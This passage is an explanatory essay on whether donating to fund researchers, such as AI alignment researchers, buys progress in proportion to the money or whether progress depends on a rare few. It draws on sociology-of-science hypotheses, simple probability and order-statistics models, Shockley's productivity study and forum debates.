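# Can donations buy research progress in proportion, or does progress depend on rare individual insight?

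## The question and the terms it needs

A person who wants a difficult research problem solved can work on it or pay others to. Suppose a software engineer could either keep her job and donate two researchers' salaries every year, or quit and become a researcher herself. If two competent researchers make about twice as much progress as one, she should donate, unless she would be more than twice as productive as each of the researchers she would fund. If progress depends on an idea that very few people can have, the two researchers may contribute almost nothing, and so may she unless she is one of those few.

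Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, while direct work means doing the research oneself. Both terms are common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers do the most good. On the movement's main forum, Yonatan Cale (2022), in *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?*, suggested that high earners stop treating the choice as a theoretical problem and ask the employer whether it would rather hire them or hire its next best candidate and receive their donation. One commenter estimated that $1 million a year would pay about nine independent researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. At that rate, roughly $110,000 each, the engineer's two researchers would cost about $220,000 a year.

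The estimate is a guess from a 2022 comment thread, with no budget behind it, but it will do for an order of magnitude. The commenter added that the nine might not be comparable to top-level researchers, "who would get funding regardless", so the million would probably go towards bringing more young people into the field and supporting them for a year or so. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that if the donor were a senior machine-learning engineer, the nine juniors might prefer mentorship to money.

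Employers in the same thread valued a year of a good person's work very differently. West had averaged about $2 million a year while earning to give and thought his work at the Centre was worth more than that. Ian David Moss, answering for the Effective Institutions Project, gave a figure of $150,000 to $200,000, because he could draw on a large pool of candidates and expected to fill posts easily once he had the budget. Neither organisation does alignment research, so the figures don't carry over. But a gap of more than ten to one within one movement suggests that the answer depends heavily on whether an organisation is short of people or short of money. These valuations can also change quickly. Some months later, an employer in the thread guessed that the sum they would pay for a year of such work had fallen two- to threefold.

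### Rare insight, proportional progress, and reach

Arguments about this choice often treat three separate questions as one, although answering one does not settle the others. Are important insights rare, in the sense that few researchers ever have one? Does expected progress rise in proportion to money? Can donors get money to the people who have the insights?

Rare insight is compatible with proportional returns. Suppose that each researcher independently has a probability *p* of one in a thousand of finding the idea a field needs. The probability that at least one of *N* researchers succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 1.0 per cent for ten researchers and 2.0 per cent for twenty. Doubling the money doubles the chance of success, even though nearly every researcher will fail. Returns stop being proportional only when the number of researchers is large. A thousand researchers have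 a 63 per cent chance of success, and two thousand have an 86 per cent chance.

That sum holds only if each additional researcher has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakthrough as the last. Someone who believes that progress depends on a few people will reject this assumption. They think most researchers have practically no chance and a handful have a much better one, so no number of hires from the first group can replace one researcher from the second. Both sides can accept that breakthroughs are rare, but they disagree about whether any competent researcher might make one or only a few people are likely to.

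Even if insight belongs to particular people, money may or may not reach them. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on how science works, says that any scheme to fund a select few rests on two separate assumptions: that some scientists contribute disproportionately, and that a funder can identify them. Two writers whom Nintil quotes both consider such scientists rare, but their views have different implications for finding them. The physicist Lee Smolin thinks that perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing ambitious programmes of their own on quantum gravity and quantum theory, and that supporting all of them fully would take a tiny fraction of a large nation's physics budget. Braben, in his book *Scientific Freedom*, assumes there were about 300 transformative researchers in the whole twentieth century. But he also believes that almost every serious researcher is capable of such work at some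 point in a career, while very few are ready to attempt it at any given moment. A funder who accepts this would have to search among millions of scientists without knowing in advance which ones to support.

Even if an organisation recognises the right person, that person may not want the job, or may already have all the money they can use, which was the commenter's worry about top alignment researchers. Cale had the impression that organisations run into hiring problems that they cannot solve with money. Jack Lewars of One for the World, a charity that took part in the thread, doubted that any hiring process, including his own, finds a uniquely good candidate. He would take the million, add perhaps $100,000 to the advertised salary, advertise again and keep the rest. He made an exception for some technical fields, where an employer might really be talking to the best programmer or mathematician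 in the world. That exception might apply to research on hard problems.

### Marginal and average returns

A donor rarely funds a whole field. Her marginal donation is the sum she adds to what others already spend, and its value is the progress that would not have happened without it. The average return, which is the total result divided by the total spending, can badly mislead her about that value.

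Suppose a field spends $10 million a year on ninety researchers and gets forty-five useful results, or 4.5 per million. A donor gives another million, the field takes on nine more people, and the yearly total rises to forty-seven. Her marginal return is two results, while the average falls only slightly, to about 4.3 per million. If she had relied on the average when deciding to give, she would have expected more than twice what she got. Her return may be lower simply because the earlier money went to the more promising people and projects.

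Returns are linear when doubling the money doubles the output. The marginal and average returns are then the same, and the engineer in the opening example can base her calculation on salaries. Returns diminish when each additional dollar adds less than the one before, as in the imagined field. Diminishing returns are not zero returns, though people sometimes confuse the two. Spending a million dollars to get two results may still be an excellent use of the money if the results matter enough.

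Participants in these debates often ask what a "mediocre" researcher is worth. They usually mean a researcher at the margin, someone competent and near the funding cut-off, whose grant depends on small changes in the budget. A donor's next dollar pays for such people, unless she knows of someone better whom other funders have missed.

A related idea is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not. Another candidate might have done a researcher's job nearly as well, and another funder might have paid for what a donor supports. A comparison of researchers and donors will be wrong if it accounts for replaceability for only one of them.

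### Output, progress and long horizons

Research output is what can be counted, such as papers, patents and citations. Research progress is movement towards solving the problem. No one can measure progress directly, so most studies measure output in the hope that it reflects progress. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) call citations an imperfect proxy for the actual use of research results, and they make their conclusions conditional on the reader accepting citation counts as a measure of impact.

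A funder can double the number of papers on a question without bringing it any closer to an answer. Progress also need not look like a stroke of genius. Nintil breaks the gene-editing method CRISPR into four steps: somebody noticed suspicious repeated sequences in certain bacteria, others worked out what the sequences were for, others turned them into an editing tool, and others improved the tool. None of these steps overturned the foundations of biology, but the result has been enormously useful. Fundamental physics may be different. Nintil reports Smolin's view that the field needs people willing to question its assumptions more than it needs cleverer mathematics. How rare important insights are may well differ between biology and physics.

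The gap between output and progress is widest for long-horizon research problems, which people expect to take years or decades, with little feedback on the way. A donor who funds a vaccine trial finds out within a few years whether the vaccine worked. If she instead pays nine people to think about the foundations of a problem, she gets nine annual reports but may not know for twenty years whether any of them led to progress. In the meantime, she can't easily correct a bad choice of people. A researcher who chose direct work also can't tell early on whether she is one of the few people with the necessary insight, if progress does depend on a few.

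### The Ortega and Newton hypotheses

Sociologists of science have long distinguished two views of how science advances. The Ortega hypothesis is that it advances through many modest contributions by average scientists, without which the great discoveries would not happen. The Newton hypothesis is that it advances mainly through a small elite whose members build on one another's work. The sociologist Jonathan Cole compared the two views in *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970). He described the first, more widespread view as one in which the great scientists stand on top of a pyramid of less distinguished and largely invisible ones.

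Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced the idea to Cole's 1969 dissertation and found the first use of the name "Ortega hypothesis" in his article of the following year. It became widely known through *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), which Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole published in *Science*. The Coles concluded from citations among physicists that a relatively small number of people produce the work on which later discoveries rest. The Spectator (1972) wrote that they had "demolished" the older belief, though critics have since disputed how much citations can prove.

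Bornmann and colleagues write that giving every institution an equal share of funding makes more sense if the Ortega hypothesis is right, and concentrating funds on top scientists makes more sense if the Newton hypothesis is. They also discuss a rival to both, Turner and Chubin's Ecclesiastes hypothesis, which holds that scientific advances come about largely by chance. A donor who believed that would reason much as in the one-in-a-thousand calculation above, which gives each researcher the same chance of success.

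However, both hypotheses describe where a whole field's progress has come from, while a donor wants to know what one more grant would add. Even if the elite did nearly everything, an extra grant could still do a great deal if it went to a member of the elite who lacked money, as Smolin believes some theorists do. If the modest contributions were indispensable, the field might by now have enough people making them.

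Both names are also slightly inaccurate. Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants comes from a 1676 letter to Robert Hooke, and the University of Seville's *On the shoulders of giants* traces the image back to John of Salisbury, who in 1159 credited it to Bernard of Chartres. In Bernard's version, dwarfs stand on the giants' shoulders and see further because the giants lift them up, not because of their own eyesight.

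That is close to what the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought. He did write that experimental science owes much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre", and the Coles quoted the passage. Hoerman and Nowicke compared the quotation with the book and found that several sentences were missing, with no mark of omission. In those sentences Ortega explains that mediocre people can succeed because science has become mechanised, so that a fair amount of physics and biology is "mechanical work of the mind" which almost anyone can do by following the method.

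In *The Revolt of the Masses*, Ortega y Gasset argues that founding physics required an effort of unification by Newton and others of his time, and that only its later development called for specialists. He adds that science needs to be reconstructed from time to time, as when Einstein had to steep himself in Kant and Mach before he could reach his own synthesis. On this view, geniuses establish the method and framework that ordinary scientists work within.

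Hoerman and Nowicke read Ortega more harshly. They think he makes no distinction between elite and ordinary scientists and puts all modern scientists, as specialists, among the mass. His praise of Einstein is hard to reconcile with that reading. On either reading, he did not hold that great scientists build on many small results, yet none of the twenty-six documents in which Hoerman and Nowicke found the phrase "Ortega hypothesis" corrected the mistake of attributing that view to him.

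In his actual view, the value of average researchers depends on the state of their field. Once the field has a framework, nine more people can each take a small section of the work, and money buys results fairly steadily. Before then, there may be nothing to divide among them.

### Where the debate takes place

Three groups have worked on these questions, mostly separately. Sociologists of science have argued about the two hypotheses since the Coles' 1972 paper, mainly using citation data. Economists of innovation compare scientists who received a grant or an award with similar scientists who did not. Nintil discusses several such studies, including one by Azoulay and co-authors on scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder of biomedical research. These comparisons come closer to the donor's question because they are designed to isolate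 what the award added, but they usually measure output.

The choice between donating and doing the research has been discussed mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The references on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page for *earning to give* include a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik on why activists should consider making a lot of money, a 2014 article by the philosopher William MacAskill on replaceability, and a 2015 piece in which Benjamin Todd urged readers to attend more to gaps in talent than to gaps in funding. The careers advice in 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests, as Cale does, asking organisations whether they would rather have your work or your donations. Readers of these sites have not settled the question. In July 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a poll and discussion, *Debate*, on whether enough effective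 altruists were earning to give, and its reading list included a post in which Peter McCluskey argued that most of them should do so by default.

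## The case that research output grows in proportion to funding

Most of the researchers a donor can hire are average. Progress grows in proportion to her funding only if each of them adds something the field would otherwise lack. People who believe they do cite the history of technology and a simple argument from probability.

### How small results add up

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a paper on how skills and ideas evolve in human populations, argues that innovation comes from society as a whole rather than a talented few. It compares a society to a brain and says that innovations don't depend on specific innovators, just as thoughts don't depend on specific neurons. Each person understands only part of how the world around them works, so people rarely reason their way to a large advance. They make small improvements, discover things by accident and combine existing ideas.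 Others copy whatever works best and improve it again, often without knowing why it works. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, calls this process "cultural ratcheting". The four steps behind CRISPR fit this description, as do simultaneous discoveries such as Darwin's and Wallace's, which *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* mentions.

If new ideas come largely from combining old ones, small results may even be worth more in a large field than in a small one. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most of these pairs are worthless, and somebody has to notice the good ones.

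*Research landscape and trends of melanoma immunotherapy* counts 12,225 researchers who published papers between 2010 and 2022 on using the immune system to treat melanoma, a skin cancer. F. S. Hodi, the most prolific, is named on 77 of the papers, or about eight if each paper's credit is divided among its authors. We can't tell from the count how many of these researchers the field needed, and perhaps half of them could have been absent without delaying any treatment.

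The argument from accumulation also assumes that people can see what works, since otherwise they don't know what to copy. A farmer with a better plough gets a better harvest, and the neighbours notice. On a long-term problem with little feedback, small results may accumulate for years before anyone knows which to build on.

### Independent chances

Average researchers may be worth hiring even if solving a problem depends on a single insight. In the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, *p* is now each researcher's chance of finding that insight in any one year, still one in a thousand. The table assumes each researcher costs roughly $110,000 a year.

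| Researchers | Yearly cost | Chance of the insight in a year | Added by one more researcher | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $11 million | 9.5% | 0.090 points | 10.5 years |
| 200 | $22 million | 18.1% | 0.082 points | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 | $110 million | 63% | 0.037 points | 1.6 years |

Going from 100 researchers to 200 nearly doubles the chance that someone finds the idea in a given year and nearly halves the expected wait. The gain falls slightly short because two researchers sometimes find the same idea in the same year, and the second discovery adds nothing. If the problem needs many different insights, less is lost to duplication, and the expected number of insights rises more nearly in proportion to the number of researchers.

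The engineer can also use the formula to work out how good she would have to be to match the two researchers she could fund. If each has chance *p*, their joint chance is 2*p* − *p*², or 0.1999 per cent. One researcher who is twice as good has a 0.2 per cent chance. The difference is one in a million, and it stays negligible however large the field is. A newcomer adds much less in a field of a thousand than in an empty one, but this affects the engineer and the two researchers equally, so she would still need about twice the chance of either one to match the pair.

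The argument holds even if some researchers have a much better chance of success than others. Progress depends, to a close approximation, on the sum of their chances, so someone with fifty times the average chance counts for roughly fifty average researchers. The argument fails only if average researchers have practically no chance.

A single donor can assume less than a government must, because she needs output to grow in proportion to funding only over a small range. A commenter under a 2023 LessWrong post put the 2022 spending on AI safety by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, at over $70 million. The engineer's $220,000 is about 0.3 per cent of that. With so small an addition, two salaries will do about twice as much as one even where returns diminish steeply. Diminishing returns would still reduce what each salary achieves, which matters a great deal when she compares giving with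 working.

If funders hire the best people first, *p* should fall as a field grows. But in a comment on *results of an informal survey on ai grantmaking*, someone who writes as a staff member of a research training programme doubts that enlarging a cohort simply lowers the bar. The commenter says that the programme's scholars have repeatedly done better or worse than staff expected, and that it is very hard to know in advance how good anyone's work will be. If that is right, the last person admitted may have nearly the same *p* as the average one. Returns would then be proportional partly because funders judge applicants poorly, since a funder who could rank them perfectly would see quality fall with every hire.

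What an extra dollar buys also depends on whether funders are short of money. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reported, mostly from word of mouth, that grantmakers had gone within a month or two from having money left over to having too little for the projects they liked. When a shortage like that begins, the next dollar goes to work that funders would have paid for a few months earlier, so it buys about the same quality as before. But an employee of FAR, an alignment research organisation, replied that FAR would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than receive that person's donations, although the gap was narrowing.

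### Help for abler researchers

Even if the sceptic is right that average researchers have no chance of the key insight, they can still save time for someone who does. For example, a programmer can turn a brilliant statistician's methods into software that others can use without being a great statistician, or even an especially good programmer. Economists call this comparative advantage. It makes sense to hand a task to someone who is worse at it if that frees the better person for more valuable work.

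A first-rate researcher might work fifty hours a week and spend fifteen of them on code, drafts and administration. If an assistant takes over all fifteen but needs five hours of the researcher's time for explanation and checking, research time rises from thirty-five hours to forty-five, or by 29 per cent. If the researcher does the work of ten average colleagues, the assistant adds the work of nearly three without contributing any ideas. Very few of the roughly 130,000 people employed on the Manhattan Project needed to understand the physics.

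This favours donating over direct work, because a donor can pay for an assistant without having any talent for research herself. But the benefit of adding assistants to one researcher is limited. The second finds little left to take over, and a third may take up more of the researcher's time than he saves. Money spent on support therefore brings proportional returns only while there are able researchers who lack it, and if the number of able researchers is fixed, the returns soon stop.

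A related argument is that a topic can use more researchers even if the best people already work on it. LessWrong users have called research topics "polygamous", meaning that a topic can take any number of researchers, and two of them get in each other's way only if they ask the same narrow question from the same background. The best people also produce methods and results that others can use, so an average researcher may do better on a topic with strong researchers than on one with none. Someone who thinks himself less clever than the researchers on the most important problem may still decide to take the second or third most important instead, as if problems were assigned one to a person in order of merit. If everyone did this, people far enough down the list would be working on trivial problems.

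Matching people to problems one by one also implies, absurdly, that someone who cares about preventing human extinction should be delighted to learn that nobody works on it, because the top position would be free. Surely it would be better news that excellent people already work on it.

The reply shows that a crowded topic can still be worth joining, but not that the next researcher adds as much as the last. Many researchers can work on the same topic, but a dollar that pays one of them is not available for another. A donor still has to ask whether the hundredth person on the most important problem would do more good than the first person on a neglected one. Malaria charities can probably absorb all the donations they are likely to get without losing much effectiveness. A research topic may not be able to, because its researchers differ so much and may have a limited number of promising directions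 to pursue.

### Christiano on how research advances

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has estimated one person's contribution in roughly this proportional way. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, and that good preparation might cut that to 5 per cent. He thought a thousand people working full time for twenty years might achieve this, so one more person would contribute a thousandth of five percentage points, or one part in 20,000.

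He called the 10 per cent made up. But with his numbers and a salary of $110,000, the whole effort would cost $2.2 billion, and the engineer could support two of the thousand people for twenty years for $4.4 million, buying one part in 10,000 of the value of the future. This calculation credits everyone equally, though the thousandth person might well do much less than the first. However, Christiano was thinking of people who join a problem that almost nobody works on. If returns diminish, those people do more than the average, and his figure is too low for them.

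He also doubted that many problems need one enormous leap. He said that many algorithmic problems are impossible, and that of the possible ones, many take a year to solve and many of the rest take ten or a hundred. People have worked on factoring large numbers for much longer, but even there they have found a long series of slightly better methods rather than a complete solution all at once. In his view, the messier a problem is, the more plausible it is that solving it simply takes a lot of work. If he is right, paying researchers' salaries buys progress, though his view rests on his impression of one kind of problem.

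Christiano returned to the subject in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had just published a long list of reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky thought alignment was extremely hard, and Christiano believed this view came largely from Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it. Christiano answered that society had spent very little total effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably also fail on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He therefore took MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as weak evidence that none exists.

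Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a refutation. To refute a technique, a critic would have to show that no version of it will work, including versions that future researchers will devise once they know more. Showing that one version fails is not enough. On this account, every additional researcher is another chance to find a version that works, much as in the calculation with *p*, except that later researchers can learn from earlier failures.

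Christiano also denied that the relevant ideas were available only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had taken the fact that no one else had written such a list as a sign that others were unlikely to contribute. Christiano wrote that a report by his own organisation, ARC, described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which were missing from Yudkowsky's list. One commenter knew of no other field where people expect progress only from those who discovered the problem by themselves; climate scientists, for example, are not held to that standard. Christiano also cited Yudkowsky's prediction that real AI would probably come from a small group as a sign that Yudkowsky misjudged how science works.

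Both men could be wrong about research in general, and Christiano offered most of his disagreements without argument. Some points on his list of agreements are awkward for the proportional view. He thought that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. In most fields people choose problems that are just within reach, whereas they chose alignment because it matters, with no assurance that anyone can solve it. He also expected that companies would be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failures that usually correct a field might come too late. He did believe that researchers could learn a lot from experiments in the meantime, and that in almost any domain it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. The calculation with *p* implicitly depends on that last claim, because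 funding a thousand researchers doesn't help if one of them has the right idea and no one can recognise it.

### Researchers who think alike

The calculation also depends on how independently the researchers think. LessWrong users have discussed this by imagining copies of Yudkowsky. If five copies were already working on alignment, a sixth should perhaps do something else, and one able person who thought differently might be worth more than two or three more copies, because the copies would share his biases and make the same mistakes. They would do well on hard work that can be split up and done in parallel, but badly on a task that needs inspiration.

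Researchers in a field read the same papers and train under the same people, so their chances of success are not fully independent. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the field's shared approach can solve a problem, and that if it can, each researcher has a one in a hundred chance of solving it in a given year. Each researcher's overall chance is still one in a thousand. A hundred researchers then have a joint chance of 6.3 per cent and two hundred have 8.7 per cent, and the chance can't exceed 10 per cent however many researchers there are. Doubling the field from a hundred adds 2.3 percentage points, compared with 8.6 if their chances were independent. Any duplication of effort would reduce the gain further.

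A donor who suspects a field is in this position should look for people with a different approach, even if they seem slightly less able, because hiring more people of the same kind adds little variety. Research on cultural evolution gives this some support. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats the variety of ideas and practices in a population as one of three drivers of innovation, along with how sociable people are and how faithfully they pass on what they know.

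### The war on cancer

Wentworth went further and argued that money can damage a field. When a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* asked why so few people were seeking public money for alignment, he answered that he would rather the field had no money than government money. His example was cancer. Politicians declared war on it and funded research heavily, and cancer treatments now pass clinical trials less often than treatments for other diseases. He found it plausible that a tenfold cut in funding would return the pass rate to normal and keep the benefits about the same.

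That was an estimate by eye from a chart. If the number of trials is proportional to funding, a tenfold cut would leave the number of successes unchanged only if the pass rate in cancer is about a tenth of the rate elsewhere, and only if the excess money is the reason it is lower. The rate could also be lower because cancer is harder to treat, or because its patients have more reason to try a treatment that is unlikely to work.

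Wentworth's second argument, which doesn't depend on the chart, is that the median researchers in a field, not the best, determine which work spreads. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise weak studies, but the median psychologist didn't, and findings that later failed to replicate became famous. If a government put $100 billion a year into alignment, Wentworth expected useless projects to make up more than 90 per cent of the field, and the people behind them to set the standards and hand out the grants. Good researchers might still do their work, but newcomers and funders would have trouble telling it apart from the useless projects.

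Another commenter doubted that a field with $100 billion a year could make less progress, arguing that even horribly inefficient systems produce more than well-intentioned hobbyists. Three hundred perfectly coordinated people, the commenter said, would have achieved far less against cancer than the sprawling field that exists. Someone else pointed to machine learning, which is huge, still advances and, as far as that commenter knew, gets much of its money from governments. Another suggested that France is strong in mathematics because it has many secure, publicly funded posts, and counted thirteen French Fields medals to fifteen American ones. France has about a fifth of America's population, so it has won far more medals per person, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the posts from everything else that is distinctive about French mathematics. Studies of what grants add are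 better evidence.

The commenter who raised machine learning thought the field might cope with its size because experiments show what works and its top conferences reject most papers. Wentworth had similarly argued that clinical trials give cancer research a good signal of progress, so some of the money does some good even if people spend much of it foolishly. He argued that alignment has no such signal. When the commenter objected that some alignment research does get decent feedback, such as work on interpreting the inner workings of AI systems, Wentworth granted that this work can lay useful foundations. But he feared that a field that chose its problems for their good feedback would neglect the most dangerous ones, which are dangerous partly because nobody sees them coming.

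When pressed on the numbers, he conceded that he was unsure whether a large amount of undirected money would do harm or good, leaving aside the risk that public money would speed up more powerful AI, which he expected to make the overall effect negative. He was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than simple multiplication implies. Yet $100 billion is about 1,400 times the $70 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly spent in 2022, so a tenfold reduction from proportional growth would still leave about 140 times as much progress. To conclude that the money would achieve almost nothing, one needs a far larger reduction or a reason to think that useless work would crowd out useful work.

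## The case that progress depends on a few people with rare insight

The argument for proportional returns fails if average researchers have practically no chance of finding what a problem needs. The economist Sherwin Rosen made a related argument about performers in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). He wanted to know why the most successful comedians, musicians and economists earn so much more than rivals most customers can barely distinguish from them (Clement 2002, *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*). Part of his answer was that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. He wrote that a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance".

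The other part was cheap reproduction. Before the phonograph, people might never hear a better singer than the best one in their town. Once Enrico Caruso could sell records all over the world, local singers had to compete with him. Ideas are even easier to copy than songs. After one mathematician proves a theorem, everyone else can use it for free, and a second, clumsier proof adds little. The economists Boldrin and Levine, whom Clement also discusses, predicted that superstars would be common wherever the main product is information that people can copy cheaply.

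Some work can be only partly divided. Several less talented lawyers may be able to replace a star because they can divide the research and preparation, even though only one can address the court at a time. Similarly, a team may be able to share all but one part of a research problem.

Rosen's theory supports the case for rare insight less than it seems to, because it explains how a slight advantage in talent can produce an enormous advantage in income. If Caruso had never sung, listeners would have bought the second-best tenor's records, and most might hardly have noticed the difference. A scientist could likewise get nearly all the credit for a discovery that a rival would have made a year later. Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that even for the arts there is no agreement on how talent relates to success. The claim that progress depends on a few people requires a large gap in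 what researchers can do, which a large gap in fame or citations doesn't establish.

### Strong-link problems

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni calls science a strong-link problem, meaning that the best results count and the rest hardly matter. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because one contaminated meal can kill you however good the others were. His main evidence is that scientists eventually drop their bad theories. Many able people once worked on phlogiston and the luminiferous ether, but those theories do almost no harm to chemistry or physics now.

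He thinks scientists still run their profession as if the worst work mattered most. By his figures, they put a combined 15,000 years of work each year into keeping bad research out of print. They also spend a lot of time on grant applications, most of which fail, and reviewers are less likely to approve papers and grants that are new, risky or interdisciplinary. He cites the biologist Sydney Brenner, who doubted that Frederick Sanger, winner of two Nobel Prizes in chemistry, would survive in science today. Brenner counted little of importance between Sanger's work on insulin in 1952 and his first paper on RNA sequencing in 1967, and another long gap before DNA sequencing in 1977. Brenner thought a modern committee would have called Sanger unproductive and refused to support him.

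However, Mastroianni's claim is about results and leaves open who will produce them. Suppose a field has a hundred projects. One turns out to be worth 1,000 units, nine are worth 50 each and ninety are worth one each, for a total of 1,540. Cancelling the worst fifty would lose only 3 per cent of the value, but a funder who couldn't identify them in advance and cancelled fifty at random would have an even chance of losing the project that accounts for 65 per cent of it.

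So the same unequal distribution can justify a small elite field or a large and wasteful one, depending on how well anyone can predict where the best work will come from. Mastroianni leans towards the large one, and wants funders to tolerate more bad and strange work so that they don't lose the best. That is nearly the opposite of cutting the field down to a few proven people, though both recommendations assume that only the best work counts.

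### When only the best result counts

A simple model shows what more researchers add when a field uses only its best result. Suppose each of *n* researchers produces one result, and the quality of the results follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. If we measure quality in standard deviations from the average, the expected quality of the best result is

*n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*.

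Here φ(*x*) is the density of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the chance that all the other researchers do worse than *x*. We multiply by *n* because any of the *n* researchers might be the best. This is one case of a general formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*.

With two researchers, the best result is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With ten it is 1.54 above, with a hundred 2.51, and with two hundred 2.75. The second hundred researchers therefore add 0.24 standard deviations, less than half of what the second researcher added.

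The outcome is very different if the quality of results has a heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution, the share of results with quality above *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), so a smaller exponent α means more extreme results. The quality of the best of *n* results then grows roughly as *n*^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Best result after doubling the number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 times as good |
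| 2 | 1.41 times as good |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times as good |
| 1.1 | 1.88 times as good |

When α is close to 1, doubling the size of the field nearly doubles the value of its best result. In this model, returns get closer to proportional as results become more unequal, because each new result, however unpromising its author, has a real chance of being far better than anything before it. This weakens the argument that average researchers are useless because results are so unequal.

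Even if the quality of results follows a bell curve, adding researchers could still help considerably, because a standard deviation of quality might be worth a great deal. If each standard deviation made a result ten times as valuable, going from 100 researchers to 200 would improve the typical best result by about a quarter of a standard deviation, making it about 70 per cent more valuable.

The model also applies to the engineer deciding whether to fund two researchers or become one. If nobody else works on the problem, the better of her two researchers' results should be 0.56 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 71 per cent of results. She would match the pair if her own work were usually at that level, which does not require her to be twice as good as either of them in any ordinary sense.

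In a field that already has a hundred researchers, a donor has to consider how likely a newcomer is to beat the existing best. One newcomer of average ability has a 1 in 101 chance, and two have a 2 in 102 chance, so two average researchers are still worth almost exactly twice as much as one. But ability matters a great deal. A newcomer whose results are on average one standard deviation better has roughly eight times the chance of beating everyone. An advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations is enough to double the chance, so a donor who can pick slightly better people than average gains about as much as one who funds twice as many average researchers.

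### Shockley's hurdles

These small advantages can also multiply within one person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, studied the publications and patents of staff at several research laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) reported that most people published little, but a few published a great deal. Some published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far bigger difference than in how fast people run a mile. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reanalysed such figures and described a typical laboratory in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years.

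Shockley's explanation was that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with changes if the journal asks for them. If the chances of clearing them are *p*₁ to *p*₈, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of those chances. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each hurdle publishes 1.5⁸, or 25.6, times as much as average. Even a 10 per cent advantage at each more than doubles output.

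Exceptional researchers can therefore be rare even if no single ability is rare. A commenter on Brian McGill's *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* pointed out that if the eight abilities are independent, only one researcher in 256 is above average in all of them. McGill found the model comforting because it implies that being fairly good at everything is better than being brilliant at one thing.

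Shockley concluded that employers paid their best researchers perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average salary for at least ten times the output. Even at double the salary, that is at least five times as much output per dollar. A donor who could hire such people at those salaries should prefer them.

But the outputs in this model still add up, as the researchers' chances did in the earlier calculation, so two average colleagues publish twice as much as one. The model gives a reason to pay more for the best people, but average researchers are still useful.

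Shockley's model may even be an argument for buying help. Suppose a researcher is 50 per cent better than average at seven of the hurdles but clears the eighth, writing, only a tenth as often as other people. His output is only 1.7 times the average. With a collaborator of average writing ability, it rises to 17 times. Several commenters on McGill's article objected to Shockley that a team needs every ability, but no one member has to have them all. Others suggested that early success could produce the same spread in output by attracting money and students, without any difference in ability.

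The statistics leave some doubt about how much more the best researchers can produce than the rest. Shockley thought productivity followed a log-normal distribution, which results when many independent factors multiply. Zener (1970) reported that the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists fit neither that distribution nor Pareto's. They did fit his own theory, in which factors also multiply but each has an upper limit. If nobody can be more than twice as good as average at anything, someone whose output depends on three factors can produce at most eight times the average. Once a field has someone near that limit, hiring more people in the hope of finding someone better achieves little.

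All of these figures count papers. Two of the eight hurdles are about dealing with journals, and Sanger's paper count would have made him look mediocre for most of two decades.

Shockley's second explanation fits the case for rare insight better. He suggested that people's power of thought might vary this much because ideas combine. Suppose an invention requires someone to hold five ideas in mind at once and see how they fit together. A person who can hold five has one combination to consider, and a person who can hold seven has twenty-one. A person who can hold only four will never make the invention, and neither will a thousand such people. They could compare notes, but someone would still have to see how the five ideas fit.

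### A minimum level of ability

If there is such a threshold, and people below it have no chance of making progress, then adding them to the field contributes nothing. Whether a donation helps then depends on how many people above the threshold still lack a job in the field.

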